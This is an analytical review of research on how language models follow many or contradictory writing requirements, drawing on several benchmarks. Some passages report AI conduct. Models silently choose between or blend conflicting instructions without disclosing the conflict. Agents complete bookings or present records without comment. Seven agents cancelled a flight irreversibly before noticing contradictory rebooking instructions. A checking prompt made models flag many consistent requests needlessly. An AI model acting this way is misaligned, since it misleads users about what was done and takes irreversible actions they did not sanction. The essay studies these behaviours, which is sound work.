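Vasileva tried three remedies, each on three models. Asking a model to plan before writing made almost no difference. With a plan, each added requirement lowered the per-requirement rate to 95.2% of its previous value, compared with 94.8% for a control group with the same token budget but no plan. Planning changed how many requirements it took for the all-pass rate to drop below 50%, but the number rose for some models and fell for others, including the strongest. A bigger token budget helped even without a plan, raising that number from three to five for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

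In the self-correction test, each model received its own output with an instruction to check and revise it. This raised the all-pass rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but did not change it for Claude 4.7 Opus. Vasileva expected the weakest model to gain most because it leaves more errors for a second pass to fix.

Retrying gave larger gains, with five attempts adding 22 to 24 points. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, at least one of five would succeed with probability $1-(1-p)^5$, and the gain would be at most 51 to 54 points, depending on the model. The five texts nearly always differed, so Vasileva concludes that the models repeated the same failure in different words.

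Differences in difficulty between prompts can also produce this result. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of succeeding on half of the prompts and no chance on the rest. A single attempt succeeds 30% of the time on average, so the formula with $p=0.3$ predicts 83% success within five attempts. But the model would solve almost all of the easier half and none of the harder half, for a total of about 49%. The retry formula is too high for the same reason that $0.41^8$ is too low, which is that both treat all prompts as equally difficult.

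For someone who wants the email written, retrying is therefore worthwhile only a few times. If a model keeps miscounting the sentences, giving it the actual count from a verifier may help more than another attempt without feedback, although Vasileva didn't test this.

### Do some requirements get in each other's way?

Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) report much stronger interactions in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*. They tested seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on their benchmark, MOSAIC. The models had to write marketing emails, product reviews, FAQ entries and internal memos with up to 20 requirements from a pool of 21, such as a given tone, short paragraphs, certain keywords and a JSON format.

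In nearly all models, responses that used the given keywords tended to miss the target range for reading ease, plausibly because a text full of prescribed business terms is harder to read. The correlation was −0.278 for Llama 3.3 70B and −0.320 for Mixtral. Other correlations are specific to one model. In Qwen3 8B, the correlation was −0.531 between replying in JSON and opening the content with a special marker, and 0.783 between keeping paragraphs short and keeping the body short.

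The two studies conflict less than their summaries suggest, because a few strong interactions can coexist with a weak average. Purpura and colleagues list only correlations stronger than 0.2, while Vasileva's headline figure is an average over every pair. Her strongest pairs also reach 0.5.

The choice of requirements also matters. For twelve requirements, Vasileva's generator rejects about 98% of the combinations it draws, so her correlations describe only the remaining 2% or so. Purpura and colleagues describe no such filter. The JSON and opening-marker requirements nearly contradict each other, because a marker placed before the JSON breaks the format. Reading ease and keywords are only in tension, so they would pass a filter for contradictions, but Vasileva's pool has no reading-ease requirement. Her study therefore can't rule out trade-offs of this kind.

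Some of MOSAIC's positive correlations rest on weak evidence. The strongest, 0.866, is between clear purpose and unambiguous language in DeepSeek-R1 8B. That model fails each requirement only once or twice in a thousand responses, so a handful of texts could produce the correlation. GPT-4o-mini also scores both requirements, and a bias against a text may lower both scores.

Studies disagree more sharply about whether a requirement's position in the list matters. Purpura and colleagues find that the Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models follow requirements near the start of the list more reliably, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude do better with later ones. Vasileva shuffles the order and finds an average absolute correlation of only 0.029 between position and success, with no consistent direction.

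Their different methods could explain much of this. Vasileva compares positions within lists of the same length. MOSAIC averages the score for position 1 over lists of every length, but only the longest lists have a position 20. Nearly all the models do worse once a list exceeds 15 requirements, so early positions would look better even if order had no effect.

List length can't explain why Mixtral, Gemini and Claude show the opposite pattern, so those three are better evidence for a real effect. But Claude and Gemini rise sharply at position 19 and fall abruptly at position 20, which looks more like an uneven mix of requirements than a steady preference for later ones. Purpura and colleagues balanced how often each requirement appeared, but couldn't directly control its position in the list. Comparing positions within lists of the same length would be a simple way to test their claim.

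### Conversations and long documents

Requirements often arrive over several messages. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places one to three requirements in conversations of four to ten user turns and checks whether the final reply meets them all. Averaged over 14 models, the share of replies that meet every requirement falls from 33.4% with one requirement to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. The share of individual requirements met stays between 33.4% and 40.1%.

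Xu and colleagues describe the fall as roughly multiplicative, but multiplying the average rates again gives too low a figure. Cubing even the highest of those per-requirement rates gives only 6.4%, about half of what they observed. The models they tested also differ widely. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, meets every requirement on 48.4% of these tasks, compared with 25.1% for the average model.

The flat per-requirement rate seems to contradict the decline in Vasileva's data, but the way the team selected tasks may explain the difference. They kept a task only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, whichever had generated the conversation, met every requirement in at least one of eight attempts. Hard combinations of three requirements are less likely to pass that filter than hard single requirements, so the longer lists that remain may be easier than a random sample of such lists.

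In conversations of four to ten turns, neither the length of the conversation nor the turn in which a requirement appeared had a detectable effect on whether the models met it, so forgetting doesn't explain their failures. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that forgetting may matter in longer conversations, citing a benchmark with 50-turn conversations in which accuracy falls.

More reasoning before the answer raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6% and Qwen3.5 9B's from 16.0% to 28.0%, while increasing the average response from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100. This need not conflict with Vasileva's result for planning, because she gave the control group the same token budget, and the budget was what helped DeepSeek V4 Pro. Room to draft and check may help more than an instruction to plan, though neither study isolates that explanation.

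In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) test newer models on longer texts. In one group of tasks, they ask for a document with an outline and attach most requirements to particular sections. For example, one section might have to be in German and contain the word "tournament" at least three times. Another group of tasks has no outline, and its requirements apply to the whole document. The scores below are weighted per-requirement averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

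| Model | Requirements for sections | Requirements for the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The stronger models do much worse with requirements for the whole document, although those tasks contain far fewer requirements. One reason may be that a slip anywhere in a long text can violate such a requirement. However, these tasks also lack an outline, which changes the work, and Goldstein and colleagues warn against placing the two groups on one scale of difficulty. GPT-5 nano does better on the tasks without sections.

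A cleaner comparison keeps the number of requirements in a section fixed and adds more elsewhere in the document. Each step up in the number of requirements elsewhere lowers the section's score by 5.5% for GPT-5 nano, 1.5% for GPT-5.5, 0.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.4% for Kimi K3. This is direct evidence that extra requirements make the others harder to meet, even when they concern a different part of the text, though the effect is small in the strongest models.

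A model that averages near 0.95 can still often miss at least one requirement in a document. LIFT attaches up to 80 requirements to a document. If a model met each of 40 requirements independently 96% of the time, it would meet all of them in about one document in five.

### Requirements that go against a habit

Some failures recur almost every time, although most of these calculations treat failure as a matter of chance. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) gave models programming tasks with six requirements each. Two of the six conflicted with how a model would normally write the program, for example by banning a popular tool. The models met those two requirements 90.5% of the time and the other four 99.8% of the time.

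The second figure combines requirements that models almost always met with a few that they almost always broke. For two web-page tasks, the models had to put the styling in separate files called CSS Modules instead of writing it into the page. They failed in 17 of 21 runs on one task and 19 of 21 on the other. Those 36 failures make up most of the 47 found in the main experiment's 1,482 checks. In a follow-up, Tang tested one model on eight other requirements of this type. It broke a ban on a Python web library called urllib in all nine runs and never broke any of the other seven requirements. The model avoided using urllib to make connections, which was the purpose of the ban, but still used it to split web addresses into their parts.

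Tang also compared three ways of writing the requirements. The models met 97.2% of them when they were written as compressed tags, 96.3% as short phrases and 97.0% as full sentences. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance, so clearer formatting didn't overcome the habits.

For the email with contradictory length requirements, a model may also write ten sentences because that is its default length, regardless of the two requirements. To check, an evaluator could ask for the same email with no length requirement and count the sentences.

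Five of the repeated failures in Tang's data came from conflicting requirements rather than habit. The models were told to use CSS Modules, which required a separate file, and also to put everything in one file, so they couldn't have done both. Tang had assumed the six requirements were compatible and noticed the conflict only when he examined the failures. He left the five cases in the count but recommends that a strict benchmark mark them as contested.

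## How often models satisfy one side of a contradiction, and how often neither

For the email with contradictory lengths, let $a$ be the share of replies with exactly five sentences and $b$ the share with at least ten. The neither rate is then

$$n=1-a-b.$$

A model that never compromises can still have a high neither rate, so a high rate alone doesn't show that a model compromises. Suppose a model always aims for five sentences and succeeds 85% of the time. The other 15% of its emails have four, six or seven sentences, and nearly all of them meet neither requirement. In general, a model that picks one side and succeeds with probability $p$ has a neither rate of $1-p$. Only the excess over $1-p$ needs another explanation, such as compromise.

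### Correcting for inability

A model may also aim for five sentences in some replies and ten in others. An evaluator can't observe the aim, but can estimate it by testing each requirement alone. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the success rates for "exactly five" and "at least ten" when each is the only length requirement. If the model aims for five in a share $q_A$ of its replies, then $a=q_A\,p_A$, so $q_A=a/p_A$. The same reasoning gives $b/p_B$ for the other side. The share of replies that one-sided attempts can't account for is

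$$u=1-\frac{a}{p_A}-\frac{b}{p_B}.$$

Suppose a model follows an instruction to write exactly five sentences 80% of the time and an instruction to write at least ten 90% of the time when given each separately. Of 100 emails it writes when given both, 40 have exactly five sentences, 36 have at least ten, and 24 meet neither requirement. At the same success rates, it must have attempted five sentences about 50 times and ten or more about 40 times. Failures in those attempts account for 14 of the 24 emails, leaving ten unexplained.

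This correction assumes that adding a second requirement doesn't make the first harder to meet, but Vasileva's decay factor of 0.922 for each added requirement contradicts this. A fairer control would pair "exactly five" with a second requirement that is compatible with it. The correction also assumes that a failed attempt at one side never satisfies the other by accident. When it does, $u$ comes out too low and can be negative.

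Refusals, clarifying questions and replies that ignore both requirements all count towards $u$, so even a large $u$ doesn't prove that the model blended the requirements. Sentence counts help to distinguish blending from these other cases. If a model asked only for five sentences nearly always misses by one, then miscounting is an unlikely explanation for many seven- and eight-sentence emails under the contradictory request.

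### Six contradictory pairs

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models on pairs of conflicting requirements that a program can check, to see whether the models prioritize the system message, where a developer puts standing instructions, over the user's message. They also recorded how often a reply met neither requirement, which was possible for every pair.

| One requirement | The other | A reply that meets neither |
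|---|---|---|
| Only English | Only French | A mixture of the two |
| All capital letters | All lowercase letters | Ordinary sentence case |
| At least 300 words | Fewer than 50 words | 150 words |
| At least 10 sentences | Fewer than 5 sentences | Seven sentences |
| Include "awesome" and "need" | Include neither word | Only one of the words |
| "Like" at least 5 times | "Like" fewer than 2 times | "Like" three times |

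Geng and colleagues combined the six pairs of conflicting requirements with 100 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan. They gave each requirement in a pair priority in turn, which produced 1,200 prompts. In the basic set-up, the system message contains the requirement with priority, and the user's message contains the task and the other requirement. One variant repeats the task in the system message, and another adds that the model must always follow the system message's requirement. They also tested all three set-ups on longer, more realistic versions of the prompts.

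Each reply counts towards one of three rates. R1 is the share of replies that meet only the requirement with priority, R2 the share that meet only the other, and R3 the share that meet neither. Partial attempts, such as a reply that mixes capitals and lowercase or an answer with a translation, count towards R3.

The models were Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The newest version dates from November 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. When given one requirement at a time, the models met it 74.8% to 90.8% of the time, depending on the model and prompt length. Inability alone could therefore cause them to satisfy neither side of a contradiction roughly 9% to 25% of the time.

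R1 was much lower when the requirements contradicted each other. In the basic set-up with short prompts, it ranged from 6.8% for Llama 3.1 8B to 47.0% for GPT-4o. These figures show that the system message had little authority, but not what the models did instead, because R1 would be zero for a model that always followed the user and also for one that always blended the two requirements.

### Recovering the neither rate

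Neither version of the paper gives overall R3 values, but one can work them out for three models. Geng and colleagues (2026), in the conference version, report an overall priority adherence ratio (PAR), which is the share of one-sided replies that follow the requirement with priority:

$$\text{PAR}=\frac{R_1}{R_1+R_2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad R_3=1-\frac{R_1}{\text{PAR}}.$$

They don't state which set-up these PAR values come from. However, R1 can never exceed PAR, because R1 and R2 add up to at most 1, and this rules out nearly all the candidates. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, PAR is 23.6%, while R1 is 32.6% when the system message stresses the priority. Only the basic set-up with short prompts keeps R1 below PAR for all three models. (Repeating the task in the long prompts misses by a tenth of a point, which rounding could explain. But Claude's neither rate would then be about zero, even though it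 failed 20% of those requirements when it got them one at a time.)

| Model | Only the requirement with priority (R1) | Only the other (R2) | Neither (R3) | Failure rate with one requirement | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.1% | 60.0% | 29.9% | 13.6% | 18.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3% | 65.7% | 14.0% | 15.8% | −2.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.7% | 47.2% | 10.1% | 14.6% | −5.3% |

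Qwen and Claude have a low R1 mainly because they follow the user's requirement. Claude did so in about two thirds of its replies. It met neither requirement in about one in seven, slightly less often than it failed a requirement given alone. GPT-4o mini followed each side almost equally often. Compromise isn't needed to explain these averages for Claude or GPT-4o mini.

Qwen, by contrast, met neither requirement about twice as often as its failures on single requirements would predict, which leaves 18.8% of its replies unexplained. Applying Vasileva's factor to allow for the added difficulty of a second requirement lowers that figure to about 12%. Clarifying questions can't account for the rest, because only one of the 1,200 replies acknowledged the conflict. Some replies may have been blends, but others may have ignored both requirements. For example, a reply in ordinary sentence case fails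 both "all capitals" and "all lowercase" without trying to reconcile them.

The recovered figures are approximate. If Geng and colleagues calculated PAR for each pair and then averaged the six values, the formula gives extra weight to pairs where a model respected the priority. The failure rate for single requirements is also an average over all twelve, but all six models favoured lowercase over capitals, more sentences over fewer, and avoiding keywords over including them. If GPT-4o mini always chose a requirement that it carries out perfectly, inability would explain none of its 10.1%. Only failure rates for each requirement could settle this.

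R3 also includes replies that few users would call a failure. Geng and colleagues removed any statement about the conflict before checking a reply. If a model only asks which length the user wants, nothing remains to check, and their diagram of the method uses a blank reply to illustrate non-compliance. GPT-4o acknowledged the conflict in 12.0% of its replies, and 51.4% of those met neither requirement. That comes to 74 replies, or about 6% of the whole test, and some of them may have been sensible questions. (How often models disclose a conflict is a separate matter, taken up in the next section.)

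Replies that offer two versions can also raise the neither rate for one pair of instructions and lower it for another. An answer in English followed by a French translation counts as meeting neither language requirement, although the user can use either half. But two blog posts of four and ten sentences have fourteen sentences together, so a program that counts the whole reply would mark "at least ten" as met.

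### Stating the priority

In one experiment in the 2025 version, the prompt labelled the requirements "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and told the model to follow the first if they conflicted. With this guidance in the user's message, R1 rose from 42.7% to 80.7% for GPT-4o mini and from 20.3% to 77.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models came within seven points of their success rates with a single requirement (85.4% and 84.2%), which leaves little room for compromise once the user's wishes are clear.

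Other models fell further short. GPT-4o reached 75.1%, compared with 90.8% for a single requirement, and Qwen 53.7%, compared with 86.4%. The gaps could come from replies that blended the requirements or replies that followed the wrong one, and R1 alone doesn't distinguish between them.

Geng and colleagues (2026) also tried social cues in place of the system message, attributing one requirement to a chief executive and the other to an intern, or contrasting a *Nature* paper with a personal blog, or the majority of experts with a minority. GPT-4o mini's PAR rose from 47.5% to between 70.0% and 77.8%. However, PAR excludes replies that meet neither requirement, so these cues could have made blending more or less common without changing PAR. The measure of "indecisive failures", in which a model has no strong preference and still disregards the priority, also includes only replies that fully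 meet one side, so it does not count halfway answers.

### Vasileva's impossible prompts

Vasileva provides newer evidence from the same 15 models she tested on compatible requirements. Her benchmark includes 444 prompts, each with a proof that no single output can meet all its requirements. One bans the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". Another asks for three sentences whose first letters spell a five-letter word. This is similar to the contradictory email, but her published results don't give separate rates for that pair of requirements.

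The paper gives two different counts of its prompts, 444 and 57, the latter made up of 19 types on three topics each. The 55,645 checks fit the larger count, since 444 prompts and 15 models give about eight requirements per output, whereas 57 prompts would need about 65. Vasileva describes 389 of the prompts as long lists of requirements that can't all be met together, which leaves 55, roughly the number of purpose-built prompts.

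The purpose-built prompts often contain two requirements that contradict each other. No response can meet both, so subtracting the two success rates from 100% gives the share of responses that meet neither. In one such pair of requirements, the model must avoid the letter "r" and also put six animals in order, all with an "r" in their names. In another, the last word of each sentence must open the next sentence, but no word may appear twice.

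| Pair, with the more successful requirement first | Success in the pair | Neither rate | Success alone | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order the animals / avoid "r" | 33% / 7% | 60% | 65% / 47% | 34% |
| Link the sentences / repeat no word | 62% / 2% | 36% | 86% / 47% | 24% |
| Include given words / avoid a letter | 73% / 0% | 27% | 98% / 47% | 26% |
| Use no digits / use integers with a given sum | 91% / 0% | 9% | 99% / 49% | 8% |

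For the animals, 60% of outputs satisfied neither instruction, which is more than we would expect from inability alone, whichever instruction the models tried to follow. Always trying to order the animals would fail 35% of the time, and always trying to avoid the letter would fail 53% of the time. For the linked sentences, 36% of outputs satisfied neither instruction, which is between the 14% and 53% expected if models always tried to follow the same one. But models that tried to avoid repeated words should have succeeded nearly half the time, and only 2% of outputs avoided them, so attempts to follow just one instruction still leave about a quarter of the outputs unexplained.

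These estimates rest on very little data. The first two pairs have three prompts each, so 15 models produce at most 45 outputs per pair. The published percentages are consistent with 15 outputs that ordered the animals correctly, three that avoided the letter, and 27 that did neither. The 45 outputs aren't independent, since they come from three versions of the same request. The last two rows probably rest on a similar number of outputs.

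Failures unrelated to compromise could also explain much of the gap. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro often refused prompts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro often failed to mark off their final answer. These five models produced 15 of the 45 outputs, the same number that remain unexplained for the animals. The success rates for single requirements already reflect some of these problems, but models may refuse more often when a request is impossible, and refusing would then be reasonable.

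In an audit of failures that came close to passing, about 27% of those sampled for the ordering puzzle contained the right order in a format the verifier couldn't read. Vasileva didn't correct this fault. It lowers the success rate both when the puzzle is paired with another requirement and when it is given alone, so it affects the unexplained share less than it affects the raw 60%.

These pairs also have no obvious midpoint. An output that meets neither of the first two requirements may list the animals in the wrong order. For linked sentences, ordinary prose meets neither requirement, because it repeats words and doesn't chain its sentences. The table shows that models can miss both sides of a contradiction far more often than they miss one requirement alone, but halfway answers are only one possible reason.

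Some of the proofs have loopholes as well. Linked sentences require a repeated word only if the text has at least two sentences, so a single sentence with no repeated words could arguably satisfy both requirements. Another prompt asks for sentences that alternate between short and long while their lengths steadily change in one direction. If the lengths must increase, a short sentence followed by a long one meets both requirements. Vasileva's audit mentions six outputs that did this, which is hard to reconcile with her statement that no output passed every requirement of an impossible prompt.

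### Which requirement survives

Vasileva draws three rules from the direct contradictions:

- *Concrete inclusion beats abstract avoidance.* Models included the required words in 73% to 100% of outputs and avoided the forbidden letter in 0% to 7%.
- *A ban beats a demand.* Models kept to the ban on digits in 84% to 91% of outputs. They met the competing demands for numbers in 0%, and for equations in 4%.
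- *Natural structure beats imposed structure.* Sentences of alternating length survived in 56% of outputs, steadily changing lengths in 7%, and a pattern of rapid growth in 0%.

She calls these rules deterministic and unanimous across all models, but a requirement that is met in 56% of outputs hardly fits that description. Under the first rule, models follow a demand over a ban, and under the second they do the reverse, so the rules describe particular pairs of instructions better than they describe a general preference for one kind.

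The success rates for single requirements suggest a simpler explanation, because in every pair models keep the requirement they meet more often when it is given alone. They include required words 98% of the time but avoid a forbidden letter only 47% of the time. They avoid digits 99% of the time, compared with 49% to 88% for the competing requirements. They produce alternating lengths 87% of the time, compared with 52% for steadily changing lengths and 64% for rapid growth.

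Ability explains only part of the pattern. If the models had tried each side equally often, a 47% success rate would have let them avoid the forbidden letter in about a quarter of outputs, but they almost never did. They seem to choose the side they can carry out, or at least the side closer to ordinary writing.

This account also explains two results that Vasileva regards as an inversion, in which models kept to ordering the animals and linking the sentences at the expense of letter avoidance and unique words. When given each requirement alone, models succeed at ordering 65% of the time and at linking 86% of the time, compared with 47% for each of the other two. By that measure, models kept the easier requirement here too, and the results don't require Vasileva's explanation. She describes ordering and linking as the harder requirements, and suggests that a model commits effort to the harder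 task and then keeps the result, as people do with sunk costs.

### Choosing between two, or among many

A model given two contradictory requirements can meet at most one. The 389 longer prompts each have eight or more requirements, and a model may be able to meet most of them, so the question is which ones it fails to meet.

There, models most often met requirements that need no counting. They avoided a forbidden word in 90% to 100% of outputs and included required words in 53% to 73%. They met requirements for tables and structured data, which a model can plan once and then produce, in 41% to 60%. They met exact character counts in at most 7% and exact word counts in 2% to 7%. Across all the impossible prompts, models met an exact sentence count 31.7% of the time.

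Vasileva interprets this as triage, with models dropping the hardest requirements first. But the ranking would look the same if models were simply unable to meet those requirements, since they also miss exact counts when all the requirements are compatible. Models met 28.2% of all requirements on the impossible prompts, compared with 40.7% on feasible prompts with eight requirements. The two groups of prompts also differ in length and in the mix of requirements, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a contradiction.

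In a more useful test, Vasileva placed one direct contradiction, between required words and a forbidden letter, in a list with two, four or six compatible requirements. Models included the words in 82% to 89% of outputs and avoided the letter in 0% to 4%, so they satisfied neither side in somewhere between 7% and 18%. In the short prompts, that rate reached 27%. Longer lists therefore didn't make models more likely to miss both sides, though with so few prompts, the test could have detected only a large effect.

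### A comparison scored by people

Deccan AI's *IF Benchmark* makes a more direct claim about compromise. The undated web page, from a company that sells evaluation services, compares GPT 5.2 High and Gemini 3.0 Pro on 278 expert-written prompts. Some prompts have compatible requirements, some have requirements in tension, and some are contradictory. Three people scored each reply from 1 to 5 on how well it followed the requirements and how well it understood the task. Full success means a 5 on both.

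GPT 5.2 High fully succeeded on about 70% of contradictory prompts, close to its rate on the other two groups. Gemini 3.0 Pro fully succeeded on 44.8%. According to Deccan AI, GPT tends to point out the conflict and propose a way forward, while Gemini more often tries to satisfy both requirements without mentioning the conflict and fully meets neither.

This describes the behaviour that the "neither" rate should capture, but the page doesn't count such replies, and the count can't be worked out from the scores. On a contradictory prompt, the scorers looked for a reply that flagged the conflict, so a five-sentence email that didn't mention it could lose marks even though it fully met one requirement. The 55.2% of Gemini's replies that fell short therefore include replies that silently chose one requirement, compromise outputs and probably ordinary mistakes.

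Deccan AI also reports that Gemini's scores cluster at 4, while GPT has more 5s and more 1s and 2s. It suggests this is likely because Gemini's silent compromises earn a 3 or a 4, but it doesn't show the scores for contradictory prompts separately. If the explanation is right, the five-point scale gives most of the available credit to a reply that meets neither requirement.

The page also gives two conflicting success rates for Gemini on prompts in tension (difficult but possible requests), 78.6% and 67.3%. With the first figure, Gemini does better than GPT on these prompts, and its success rate falls 34 points on impossible ones. With the second, it does slightly worse than GPT, and the drop is about 22 points. Deccan AI's claim that GPT handles impossible prompts better than Gemini handles difficult ones is true only with the second figure. The company says it will describe its methods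 more fully in an academic publication, which might resolve the discrepancy.

The correction for inability matters because models fail sentence-count requirements at different rates. In the study, GPT 5.2 High missed 40% of them and Gemini 3.0 Pro missed 28%. If both models aimed for "exactly five" in the contradictory email and failed at those rates, GPT would meet neither requirement more often than Gemini, without either model having tried to compromise.

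## Why models detect a conflict but answer without mentioning it

He et al. show that GPT-4o answered the contradictory email request by writing an email, without mentioning a problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet pointed out both contradictions, one about length and one about the opening line, and asked which version the user wanted. GPT-4o finds most such contradictions when asked to look for them, so its silence doesn't mean that it can't recognise them.

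### Detection and disclosure in ConInstruct

*ConInstruct* starts with 100 short, human-written instructions for six tasks, such as writing an email, a plan or a review. GPT-4o then added six types of requirements to each instruction (content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style) and proposed new requirements that contradict them. Two annotators corrected the results, and a third reviewed them.

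In six of the nine types of conflict, two requirements of the same type contradict each other, as the two sentence counts do. In the other three, a required phrase contradicts a rule about keywords, content or style, such as an informal greeting in a text that must be formal. The team added one contradictory requirement at a time to the end of each instruction, which produced 864 instructions, each with a single conflict.

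In the detection test, a model reads an instruction, gives an explanation, and answers yes or no to whether the requirements conflict. The score is F1, which penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{found}}{2\times\text{found}+\text{missed}+\text{false alarms}}$$

DeepSeek-R1 averages 91.5% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3%. He and colleagues compare these scores with random guessing, which averages 49.4%, but a model that always answered "yes" would do better, averaging about 66%. Llama 3.1 8B scores 65.9% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 67.1%, so neither shows much ability to distinguish contradictory instructions from consistent ones.

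A separate test gave six models instructions with one to six conflicts and simply let them respond. GPT-4o sorted the 3,600 replies by whether they ignored the conflict, asked for clarification, or acknowledged the conflict and chose a solution. Its labels matched human labels on 98% of a sample of 400 replies.

The table compares the two tests. The paper gives only F1 for detection, but each model's nine scores share the same 100 consistent instructions, so one can work out the counts that reproduce those scores.

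| Model | Detection F1 | Conflicts found when asked | Consistent instructions wrongly flagged | Replies disclosing a conflict, with one or two present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 91.5% | 92% | 8% | a minority |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (September 2025) | 87.3% | 99% | 26% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 86.6% | 86% | 9% | 32% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 84.9% | 85% | 13% | at most 2.5% |

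DeepSeek-R1 has the best F1 for detecting conflicts because it raises fewer false alarms. Claude 4.5 Sonnet finds more of the conflicts, including 95 of the 100 about length, yet it mentions a conflict in fewer than half of its ordinary replies, asking for clarification in 36% and saying how it resolved the conflict in 9%. GPT-4o answers 97.5% of the conflicting instructions without mentioning the conflict.

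Claude models disclose conflicts more often when an instruction contains more of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's disclosure rate peaks at 64% of replies when there are five or six conflicts. An appendix sample of 100 of its replies across all six conflict levels gives 71%, which is higher than that peak, so I trust the direction of the trend more than the exact percentages. The gap between detection and disclosure is clearest in Qwen2.5 32B, which detects that something is wrong nearly every time an instruction contains more than two conflicts but still answers without saying so.

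He and colleagues also tested whether the order of two contradictory requirements affects which one models follow. For each of three conflict types (content, keywords and phrases), they took 100 instructions and placed the new requirement either before or after the one it contradicts. Models followed the later requirement more often. That pattern favours ten sentences in the email request, where "at least 10" comes near the end, although the team didn't run this experiment on length conflicts. The result needn't contradict Vasileva's finding that position hardly matters for compatible requirements. A later requirement that contradicts an earlier one can look like a correction, whereas a compatible one gives the model no reason to drop anything.

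### Telling models to check first

In another experiment, the team added a prompt that told four models to look for conflicts first and, if they found one, to point it out and ask for clarification instead of writing.

| Model | Asks about a single conflict, without the prompt | With the prompt | Wrongly flags a consistent instruction, yes-or-no test | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 13% | 40% |
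| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 28% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 9% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 14% | 22% |

With the prompt, GPT-4o almost never answered a contradictory instruction without mentioning the conflict, but it also asked for clarification on 40 of 100 consistent instructions, all of which it had carried out without the prompt. If one request in twenty were contradictory, about nine in ten of its interruptions would be unnecessary.

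Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, helps to show what changed. It separates how well someone tells two kinds of case apart from how readily they raise an alarm. If $H$ is the share of contradictory instructions that a model flags and $F$ the share of consistent ones, its discrimination is

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, whereas flagging more instructions of both kinds can leave it unchanged.

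GPT-4o's discrimination ($d'$) is about 2.2 in the yes-or-no test and 2.0 with the checking prompt. The prompt made it flag more instructions but did not make it better at recognising the contradictory ones. Discrimination fell for the other three models, most sharply for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from about 2.4 to 1.5. The two tests used different mixes of conflicts, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign that the checking prompt improved discrimination in any model.

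### Newer models and agents

The newest model in ConInstruct dates from September 2025, and all four models in the prompt experiment date from 2024. Later studies find much the same failure to mention conflicts, though each changes the task.

The closest evidence comes from *Silent Arbitration*, the study of opposing personas. Models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of responses when asked directly whether a model could satisfy both personas, but in only 22% of ordinary answers. Another 36% of ordinary answers mentioned some tension without calling the personas incompatible. The gap is 14 percentage points if those answers count as disclosure and 50 if they don't. The gap also varies by model. Llama 3.1 8B acknowledged nearly every conflict when asked but rarely mentioned one in an answer, while Gemini Flash-Lite was the most likely to raise the conflict without being asked.

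Xu and colleagues found even less disclosure in their test of video instructions. Models stated that the requirements couldn't all be met in only 60 of 1,000 replies to contradictory instructions. Of those 60 replies, 54 named every requirement involved, so models that reported a conflict had usually identified it correctly. But the count includes only explicit statements, so it can't distinguish models that detected a conflict without mentioning it from models that missed it.

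Leaving a conflict unmentioned is riskier when a model acts as an agent, carrying out tasks through software tools. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models as agents, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is feasible, and the other contains a single change, such as a contradictory requirement, that should make the agent refuse or ask.

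In the pairs that tested contradictory requirements, the agents passed 90% of the feasible tasks and 41% of the contradictory ones. Claude Opus 4.7 passed both versions in 68.6% of pairs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 63.5%, compared with 40.6% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% for GPT-5.4. Each model attempted each task once, and there were only 30 to 39 pairs for each kind of problem, so differences of a few points aren't enough to rank the models.

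The 41% isn't a disclosure rate either. On tasks that change something, an agent passes the contradictory version only if it explicitly refuses or asks *and* leaves the requested action undone. An agent that chooses one requirement, acts on it and reports the choice therefore fails, even though a user might be happy with that.

Some of the failures were clearly silent, however. In one request, the user told the agent to book the same cabin class and also a different one. Gemini 3 Flash picked a class and completed the booking without comment. In another, the user asked for records "both marked resolved and not marked resolved". Gemini 3 Flash looked up project records 35 times and then presented one resolved record and one unresolved record, as if the user had asked for one of each. It never said that no record could meet both conditions.

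In a third case, seven models cancelled a flight before detecting that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. They disclosed the problem, but by then the traveller had no flight. Disclosing a conflict after an irreversible action helps the user much less than noting it above a seven-sentence email, because the user can discard the email.

### Models may not check unless asked

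The simplest explanation is that models can compare the requirements in an instruction but don't do so by default. In the yes-or-no test, comparing them is the whole task, and the model must give an explanation before its verdict. An email request requires neither, so a model can start writing without comparing the fifth requirement with the twelfth.

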